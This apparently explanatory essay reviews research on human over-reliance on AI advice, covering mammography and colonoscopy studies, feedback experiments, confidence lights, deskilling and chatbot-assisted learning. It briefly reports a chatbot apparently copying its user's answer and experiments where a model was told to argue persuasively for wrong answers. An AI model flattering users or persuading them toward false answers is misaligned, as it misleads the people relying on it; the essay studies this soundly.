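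Assigning cases to the AI avoids disagreements by removing the second opinion. If the AI confidently clears a scan with a tumour on it, no radiologist checks it. Responsibility for the error presumably shifts to the hospital that chose the system or the company that made it. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools American regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act alone. A hospital could check whether the system was getting worse by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans assigned to the AI, but this wouldn't catch errors in scans outside the sample.

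Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports on a Swedish breast screening trial in which radiologists and an AI examined the mammograms of 54,991 women. Any reader, human or AI, could flag an examination. Radiologists then discussed the flagged examinations, settled any disagreements, and decided which women to recall for more tests.

| Who flagged the examination | Share recalled after discussion |
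|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% |

Examinations flagged by a radiologist were three times as likely to lead to a recall as those flagged by the AI. Yet cancer was found in 22% of the cases the AI flagged and only 3.4% of those a radiologist flagged, apparently counting only women who were recalled. The share was highest, at 25%, when one radiologist and the AI had both flagged the examination. Karen Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues think the problem lies in how people interpret and act on the AI's findings.

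The radiologists may well have discounted the AI's flags, but these figures don't prove they were wrong to. If they recalled only the most convincing of the AI's cases, a high share of those women would have cancer even if nearly all the dismissed flags were false alarms. To settle the question, we would need to know how many women whose AI flags were dismissed later turned out to have cancer. A screening programme could also hide whether the AI or a radiologist raised each flag until the discussion was over, provided the AI's marks looked the same as a radiologist's.

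## Does feedback teach people when to trust the AI?

To weigh an AI's reading of a scan against her own, a radiologist needs to know how often the AI is right and, ideally, on which scans it does worse than she does. With outcome feedback, she learns the correct answer after each case. A performance summary shows her record and the AI's over many cases. A reliability signal, such as a confidence percentage or a coloured light, appears beside the advice and shows an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

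### What each kind of information teaches

Outcome feedback is the most detailed, because someone reading scans can link each error to the scan that caused it. After seeing the AI misread several scans with implants, she may start to doubt it only on scans with implants. But a good AI makes few errors for her to learn from. If it is right 98% of the time, she has a 55% chance of seeing no errors in 30 cases.

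A summary of a whole department's cases can reveal a pattern that no single radiologist would notice, but its value depends on how it divides the cases. If it gives only overall accuracy, say 90% for the AI and 80% for the radiologist, her best response is to follow the AI every time, which gives 90% accuracy and no synergy. Suppose it also shows, as in the earlier implant example, that the AI is right on 95% of ordinary scans but only 60% of those with implants, while she is right on 80% of both. If one scan in seven shows an implant, and she relies on herself for those and follows the AI on the rest, the team reaches 93%.

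A user doesn't have to remember anything to use a reliability signal, but she also needs to see outcomes to find out whether the signal is accurate.

Researchers can also teach people about their own skill before introducing the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants looked at 100 images of cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. They got feedback after every image. After each block of 50, they also saw what their chance of winning a $4 bonus would have been, based on the average squared error of their estimates. The researchers introduced the AI only after this training, and said that it was about 94% accurate on similar images.

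### Judging the AI by how often it agrees

People who never learn the outcomes may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people with limited feedback judged a model's overall reliability this way, according to Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*.

This isn't foolish. If a person is usually right, an AI that often contradicts her is probably often wrong. Take yes-or-no questions on which the person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

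*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*).

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is 70% accurate | Agreement with an AI that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 70% | 58% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The people who most need good advice learn the least from how often they agree with an AI, because someone who is only guessing agrees with every AI half the time, however good it is. An expert would notice that she agrees with the better AI more often.

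Agreement is even more misleading when the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and tries two AIs that are equally accurate. One makes the same 20 mistakes as she does, so it always agrees with her. The other gets 20 different questions wrong, so it agrees with her on only 60. If she judges them by agreement, the first will look perfect and the second poor, even though only the second can help her catch her mistakes, because it disagrees with her on all 20.

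*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) gives some evidence that people do reason this way. People rated a decision aid with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than one whose errors followed the opposite pattern. But compared with an aid that made random errors, only the difference in predictability was statistically significant. A chatbot that copies its user's answer, as GPT-4 sometimes seemed to do in the trial by Everett and colleagues, would also do very well on this test.

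Without feedback, people can still use other clues to judge an adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people without feedback learned which human advisers were better. When advisers estimated the years of historical events, people could recognize a bad adviser from a wildly wrong guess. In another experiment, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which is a reliable guide only to the extent that the shared answers are correct. Such clues may be scarcer with AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received an AI's recommendations without explicit feedback showed no learning over time as a group.

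### The ten studies that gave feedback

Berger and colleagues asked whether missing feedback could explain the poor average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. In the latest version of their re-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), they report that only ten of the 74 studies gave people outcome feedback during the main task. Those ten supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. They also cite a separate survey that found outcome feedback in only six of 124 studies.

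The table shows average synergy, measured as Hedges' *g*, with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true average is inside the interval.

| | No feedback | Feedback | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 2.4 |
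| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 21 |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.6 |

The Bayes factor compares models in which feedback makes a difference to synergy with models in which it doesn't. A factor of 21 means the data are 21 times as likely under the first set. If both sets seemed equally plausible beforehand, that raises the chance that feedback is associated with synergy from 50% to about 95%. A factor of 2.4 raises it to only 70%, and a factor of 0.6 lowers it to 37%. Researchers usually treat anything between a third and three as weak evidence either way, so the evidence is weak in the overall comparison and strong only in the one with explanations.

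Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn to verify the AI's reliability. For example, the AI's explanations might tend to mention an irrelevant part of the image when its answers are wrong, but a person could learn this only if she were told which answers were wrong.

A strong difference between the groups doesn't establish that teams with feedback achieved synergy. For all studies with feedback, the Bayes factor for synergy differing from zero was 0.92, which is no evidence in either direction. For studies that also provided explanations, it was 4.0, which is moderate evidence, but it is based on 24 effect sizes from at most five papers.

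None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks, or an AI whose ability is closer to people's. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. This makes those characteristics a less likely explanation for the effects, but unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain them. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

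They also think their estimate may be too low, because most studies averaged performance over all trials, including early trials before people had learned anything. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, people gradually came to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. Following the better AI brings the team's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the team can exceed it only if people also learn which cases to decide themselves.

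### Assigning feedback at random

Ahn and colleagues varied feedback in two online experiments with a total of 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some participants were told what each couple had decided before they judged the next one. The AI classified about 79% of new couples correctly. Its estimates came with no explanation, a chart of the factors that influenced its estimates in general, or a chart of the factors that influenced its estimate for that couple.

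The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate).

If a person first estimates 50% and the AI estimates 70%, a final estimate of 60% gives a weight of 0.5, and a final estimate of 70% gives a weight of 1. Going past the AI's estimate to 85% gives 1.75, which the researchers call overshooting. Moving away from it to 40% gives −0.5, which they call contradicting.

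Feedback raised the average weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Accuracy improved less, with errors falling by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the change could be due to chance (*p* = 0.37). Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of overshooting rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share of contradicting rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often began to contradict the AI after following it on a couple where their own first estimate had been better.

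That is a poor lesson to draw from one case. If the AI correctly gives couples a 70% chance of wanting another date, about three in ten still won't want one. Someone who trusts the AI less each time this happens is reacting to luck. Even the small gain in accuracy might partly reflect the scoring. Ahn and colleagues used the absolute difference between estimate and outcome, which rewards extreme estimates. For a couple with a 70% chance, an estimate of 100% has an average error of 30 points, while the correct estimate of 70% has an average error of 42.

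Ahn and colleagues randomised explanations as well as feedback, so their experiments also test the most promising result in the re-analysis. They found no sign that feedback and explanations worked better together, on either reliance or accuracy. The AI was the same in every group, so a better team score would have meant more synergy. But people had only ten scored couples to learn from, and a bar chart of which factors influenced the AI may not help anyone predict when it will be wrong. The experiments are evidence against the idea that feedback plus any explanation produces synergy, though synergy might still appear in a longer experiment with clearer outcomes.

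### A good record and the first error

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show more clearly what people learn from feedback. Students answered 30 difficult two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, this was always the correct answer for some students and always the wrong one for others.

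In the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers assigned feedback at random. The fifth question was always the one the student had already answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who switched to the wrong answer after a conversation.

| The AI's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
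|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record did not significantly affect whether students deferred to it. Nearly half gave up a correct answer they were confident in to follow an assistant that had been wrong all four times, but far fewer did so when they received feedback.

But when the AI had been right every time, feedback appears to have made students more likely to follow its next wrong answer. After the AI got four questions right, 67% of the students who had seen the outcomes followed its wrong answer to the fifth, compared with 38% of those who had seen the same advice without outcomes. With around 50 students in each group, a gap that size is unlikely to be chance. The feedback showed students how good the AI had been so far, but nothing in the first four questions could have shown them that the fifth was different. The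 ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues may have had a similar effect.

Outcome feedback can quickly correct people's view of a bad AI. With a good AI, its effect depends on whether the errors have something in common, because people who see enough similar errors can learn where to be careful. When the errors have nothing in common, accurate feedback mostly teaches people to accept all of the AI's advice, which raises total accuracy but also increases over-reliance when the AI is wrong.

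Students who received feedback could still be persuaded by a bad AI's arguments. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, 61% adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question after it had made four straight errors. Students had little confidence on that question. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, the figure was 89%. Students' reliance began high and fell when they saw errors, which is a reason to give feedback from the first day of use. The AI was less persuasive when it gave only an answer. When the third experiment replaced the conversation with one line stating the supposedly correct answer, 6% of students with feedback followed an AI that had always been wrong, compared with 21% after a conversation.

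Students without feedback were somewhat aware of the problem, but this awareness didn't affect what they did. In the second experiment's exit survey, they said that the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one.

### A traffic light beside the advice

An interface can signal how reliable AI advice is before the outcome is known. The best recent test of this is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint of a follow-up trial by Qazi and colleagues. The 72 physicians with AI training each received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the team's earlier trial, reading the recommendations was optional, and three of them contained planted errors.

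Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, the rating is the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also wrote the advice, so its rating was not independent. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise.

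Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *p* = 0.016). The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the cues raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered the six-case average by 14 points. A 7.6-point gain would offset about half of that loss, although the two trials used different models and physicians.

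The result needs some caution. The trial analysed 72 physicians, but its registry entry, as reproduced by the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026), gives a target of 50. Recruiting more people makes a chance finding more likely only if the researchers decided to do it after looking at the results. Both groups had the AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians with the light did better than physicians without AI, or better than ChatGPT alone. A single average also can't show whether the light made anyone reject good advice.

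The light may have made physicians more alert, or it may just have given them a second piece of advice to follow. A physician could have improved her score without thinking any harder by accepting the recommendation only when the light wasn't red. To separate these explanations, researchers could give another group the same number of warnings on randomly chosen cases. If the light helps by making physicians more alert, random warnings should help a little too. If physicians are following the light, random warnings should make them reject good advice and miss errors in cases without a warning.

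The two cues also need separate tests, since everyone who saw one saw the other. The test-accuracy figure is the same for every case, so, like a general warning, it can't show people which answers to doubt. But wording it as "wrong in 6% of cases" instead of "94% accurate" may make people more careful. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute presented the same error rate as either a level of accuracy or a risk of error, and emphasising the risk did more to limit the AI's influence.

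### When the light is wrong

A physician who relies on the light can be misled by its mistakes as well as ChatGPT's. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 100 cases and a physician without a light catches three of them. With a light, she catches 70% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the rest, because the absence of red reassures her. She then catches almost six errors if the light marks eight of the ten, but fewer than three if it marks only three, which is slightly worse than having no light. With these numbers, the light helps her only if it marks more than a third of the AI's errors.

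The planted errors probably make the light look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote those errors into the recommendations, so a model rating them could detect a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself. When ChatGPT makes a real mistake, GPT-5.1 is likely to rate it as correct, and the other two models may do so as well. Shi and colleagues found more overlap between the errors of two AI models than between those of a person and a model. A real mistake that the rating models missed would get a confident rating, and a physician would have less reason to check it than if she had seen no light.

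The opposite problem is a red light on correct advice. If ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90% and the three models are on average 85% confident in a recommendation, the light is red even though the advice is probably right. A physician who takes red to mean "wrong" rather than "look again" would reject a lot of good advice. The number beside the light should help her avoid this mistake, but the veterinary radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues reacted strongly to a red triangle even though they could see the percentages.

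If the models can detect most errors, a hospital might do better to withhold the doubtful recommendations or have the software request new ones. A light makes more sense when the ratings are informative but too unreliable to act on alone.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Feedback in an experiment usually appears within seconds and is always correct. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory it may arrive long after the advice, as with diets and investments. It can also be hard to interpret, since someone whose job application fails can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was at fault. For historical or political questions, people may never settle who was right.

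In many jobs, the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have. When a mammogram looks suspicious, the patient has more tests, so the radiologist soon learns if it was a false alarm. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, nobody does a biopsy, and the mistake may stay hidden for years. The radiologist therefore sees many of the AI's false alarms but few of the cancers it misses, and may conclude that it is too cautious even if those misses are its worst fault.

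A hospital might try to fill the gap by comparing the AI's answers with the doctors' final diagnoses, but doctors who have seen the AI's answers may have copied its mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors accept all of its correct answers and half of its errors. The AI's answers then match the final diagnoses in 90 cases, so the hospital would estimate its accuracy at 90%, and that estimate would rise if doctors accepted more of its errors. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) describes the same problem for companies that train AI on human decisions, and recommends having outside experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients.

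Case review applies that advice to the people using the AI. A few specialists diagnose a sample of past cases without seeing the AI's answer or the original decision, and the department then compares their diagnoses with both. The sample should include cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, since at least one of them must have been wrong. It also needs some randomly chosen cases where they agreed, to catch mistakes they shared. Finding those mistakes can take a lot of reviewers' time. If both were wrong in 2% of the cases where they agreed, reviewers would have to go through an average of 50 to find one.

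Doctors can still learn from late outcomes if the hospital records what they and the AI each concluded at the time. When a cancer appears two years after a clear mammogram, the hospital could send the radiologist the old scan with her own reading and the AI's, so she can see whether the AI led her to dismiss something. She can't learn much from one case about how often this happens, but a year of cases from the whole department could show which cancers the AI tends to miss.

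A reference set, which is a collection of past cases with confirmed answers, like the labelled cell images, gives faster feedback. People work through the cases with the current AI and learn each answer straight away. They see the AI's real output instead of the false advice used in training with planted failures. The drawback is that a 98%-accurate AI would make only one error in 50 cases. The hospital can add more cases that the AI gets wrong, but then it has to tell people that the set is harder than their daily work, or they will trust the AI too little afterwards. It also has to leave out any scans used to train the AI, because the AI may do better on those than on scans from new patients.

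## Do the benefits last, and does the person's own skill survive?

A method against over-reliance can stop working in two ways. People may learn to rush through the extra step it adds, so that the step still takes time but no longer makes them think. Or their own skill may fade because the AI does most of the work, so that they think about its advice but can't tell when it is wrong.

Researchers can detect either problem only if they separately measure how often people are right with the AI, how often they are right without it, and how many of the AI's errors they catch. A method can improve one of these and harm another. For example, a driver who uses a satnav may arrive on time every day and get lost without it, but still notice when it misdirects her near home.

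Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment has only one short session, which is too little to show either change. Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment took several days, but even there the aid's first and last errors came in the same session.

### When the extra step becomes a habit

A doctor can sit through a forced pause or type in a first answer without thinking, and this rarely gets her into trouble. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor who always accepts its advice is wrong in only one case in 20, and she may not learn of that error for months.

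A step added to reduce over-reliance takes the same time even if its benefit fades. Suppose the step adds ten seconds to each case, and a user who handles 100 cases a day spends about 17 minutes a day on it. If it helps her catch two extra errors a day at first, she spends about eight minutes for each one. If three months later it helps her catch only one extra error every two days, she spends about 33 minutes for each one.

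A hospital could look for signs of this in its records, such as first answers getting quicker or typed reasons getting more alike. But quicker answers may only mean that staff have improved with practice. A stronger test is whether they still catch as many of the AI's errors, which may require planting some, as airport security does with fake threats. Using forcing on only a few cases, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest, might also keep it from becoming automatic, but only a trial lasting months could confirm that.

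### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence that skill may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

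The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 examinations they did without AI before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was observational and had no clinics that never got AI for comparison, and other things changed at the same time.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

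The largest falls were at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, including one that dropped 12 points from 39.7%. This could be regression to the mean, because a clinic with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, regardless of any new equipment. Detection of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

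Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, no higher than the rate without AI before its introduction. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered detection even when doctors used it. The patients may have changed or schedules may have become busier, but doctors may also have begun to search less carefully, with or without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI will overstate its benefit. Examinations with AI did 2.9 points better than those without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than examinations before AI arrived.

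Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

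| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI hadn't raised their detection rate, so perhaps they had never relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement during the study could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

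Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect disappears once the AI is removed. A three-year study at one Japanese centre counts against this explanation. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of the centre's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use in the other rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others showed no significant change.

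Three years of experience could have hidden some loss of skill there too. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI. Still, two studies found no lasting decline, so the Polish result is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

It also isn't clear that the Polish doctors lost any skill. A doctor used to the AI's boxes may search less thoroughly without them but still recognise an adenoma just as well when she looks at it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. If the problem is attention, a reminder at the start of an AI-free day might fix it, whereas lost skill would need practice.

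### Giving the task back

One way to keep people in practice is to have them do the work themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

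Everyone was poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took it over. Everyone else kept the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups that had included manual control detected significantly more failures than before.

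Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring during the remaining 40 minutes of automation. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists the experiment among studies showing that such designs improve performance and maintain fading skills, but the result is about noticing failures and doesn't show that people became better at doing the engine task alone.

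In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload is low. Casner, Geven and colleagues then tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

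This suggests that practice has to include the part of the job the machine has taken over. A pilot who flies by hand while the computer navigates is practising the skill that seems to fade least. Similarly, a radiologist who writes her own reports but takes the diagnosis from an AI is practising writing but not diagnosis.

Working unaided also leads to more errors when the AI improves accuracy. If a radiologist is right on 80% of scans alone and 92% with the AI, doing 5% of her scans without it adds six errors per 1,000 scans. The hospital could avoid most of these by running the AI after she has filed her reading and asking her to reconsider any disagreement, which amounts to having her judge before she sees the AI's answer. But she might then search less carefully because she knows a check is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when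 they expected AI support. She could instead practice on old scans with confirmed diagnoses, which would pose no risk to patients but would take time away from current scans.

### AI in training and AI at work

An AI that helps someone learn a task may not be the most helpful one for doing it. He, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these two uses in *Tool and Tutor?*, an experiment with 336 second-year medical students at a Chinese hospital. All the students attended a lecture on lung disease and then a 25-minute recorded workshop on real cases. For half of them, the lecturer in the workshop also explained an AI's markings and cancer estimates for ten cases. The students then judged whether the growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous, and half of each training group could see the AI's output for these scans.

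The AI alone was right on 85% of the scans. Most of the students' accuracies below are calculated from the published results.

| | Ordinary training | Training with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students working alone | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| Students with the AI | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| With the AI, when it was right | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| With the AI, when it was wrong | 66.7% | 65.5% |

Training with AI improved students' accuracy both with and without the AI. It led them to accept more of the AI's correct answers but didn't help them catch its errors, and they were still less accurate than the AI alone. They answered incorrectly in 15.5% of the cases the AI got right, so by the earlier formula they would have had to correct about 88% of its errors to match its accuracy, but they corrected 65.5%.

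He and colleagues argue that the students had come to understand the task better, because mere familiarity with the AI would also have made them accept more of its wrong answers. That's plausible, but greater trust in the AI could have made students accept more wrong advice while better knowledge of lung scans helped them reject it, so that the two effects cancelled out.

When working alone, students who had trained with the AI were more accurate overall than those who had ordinary training because they raised fewer false alarms. But they also caught fewer of the cancers, about 75% compared with 79%. A hospital that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm might not count this as an improvement.

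The experiment also doesn't show what happens after people have worked with an AI for a while, because none of the students who used it on the 30 scans later took a test without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did include such a test, with almost 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

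Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a guarded version that gave hints without giving away the answer, and a third group practised without AI. All then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results compared with the group that had no AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
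| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded chatbot | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative differences, so a pupil who would have scored 60 on the test after practising without the chatbot would score about 50 after practising with it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch".

The guarded version prevented the harm, which fits Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learned more from explanations without answers. But pupils who used it learned no more than those with no AI, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems, so their practice results were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

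The pupils were learning new material, so the 17% loss isn't an estimate of what an experienced doctor would forget. It may be more relevant to trainee doctors, who could spend their first years with an AI that answers every question before they have tried. The experiment also doesn't show how well the pupils could catch a chatbot's errors, since the final test gave them no chatbot answers to check.

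### A trial that measures all three

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose formulas for two of the results. The first measures synergy as the team's gain over the better of the person and the AI:

(team − better of the two) / better of the two.

If a doctor scores 80% alone, the AI 90% and the team 92%, the result is 2/90, or about 2%. The second measures the change in unaided skill:

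(later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests.

If the doctor's score without AI falls from 80% to 76% in a year, she is losing four points a year, even if she and the AI together still score 92%. Di Santi and Florida tried these measures only in a computer simulation, with no human participants. They don't propose a separate count of the AI errors that people catch.

A trial could measure all three results by randomly assigning doctors to work for a year without AI, with an AI that gives plain advice, or with the same AI plus a method such as judging first. At the start, after three months and at the end, they would take these tests:

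- **With the AI:** doctors in the two AI groups judge a representative set of cases, in which the AI is wrong about as often as in daily work.
- **Without the AI:** doctors in all three groups judge cases of similar difficulty on their own.
- **Catching errors:** doctors in the two AI groups judge a set with extra AI errors, and the researchers count both the errors they correct and the correct answers they spoil.

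Without the extra errors, researchers would need about 2,500 cases to collect 50 errors from a 98%-accurate AI. The group without AI would show how much doctors change over a year without it, which the Polish study couldn't show. If both AI groups got worse at working alone but the group that judged first declined less, judging first would have protected some of that group's skill.

To find out whether the method's effect wears off, the researchers could introduce it to half of the doctors at the start and to the other half after six months. They could then compare the new users with the doctors who had used it for six months, at the same time and with the same version of the AI. Without the delayed start, the effect of an update to the AI could be mistaken for a change in the doctors.

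Doctors may try harder in a test than on a busy afternoon, so the researchers should also switch the AI off on random working days. If the doctors' unaided accuracy fell on those days but not in the tests, they would probably have kept their skill but become less attentive. Removing the AI for a month at the end would show whether their accuracy recovered.

Such a trial would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. A single hospital can't run a trial this large for every new system, but it could occasionally test its own staff without AI. Sánchez proposes studying whether such tests, along with records of how often doctors overrule the AI, work as safety indicators.

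A method may improve some of the three results and worsen others. Suppose it raises doctors' accuracy with the AI from 90% to 91% but lowers their unaided accuracy from 80% to 75%. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of cases, overall accuracy still rises by about 0.9 points. But if the doctors who lost unaided skill also catch fewer of the AI's errors, an update that makes the AI less accurate could turn that gain into a loss.

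## Do these methods work when the AI writes, plans and acts?

In most experiments on over-reliance, people get one AI suggestion about one case, and the researchers know the right answer. But a chatbot can write a ten-page report or a computer program. An AI agent, which uses a language model to carry out a series of actions, can search someone's files, buy a ticket and send an email. People overseeing this kind of work have much more to check, and often there is no single right answer to check it against.

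Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the report has only a 45% chance of being free of errors. Someone who spends a minute checking each claim will take 40 minutes to find, on average, less than one error. If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, many will skip the checking.

Judging first is also harder to apply when the AI writes. A radiologist can write down a diagnosis before she sees the AI's, but a programmer who has written the whole program no longer needs the AI to write it. Two good essays can make different arguments, so a difference between a writer's draft and the AI's doesn't mean either is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion,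 which makes over-reliance harder to measure.

### Writing before using the chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether people write better essays if they start without AI. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution the company had caused. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

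| When people could use the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

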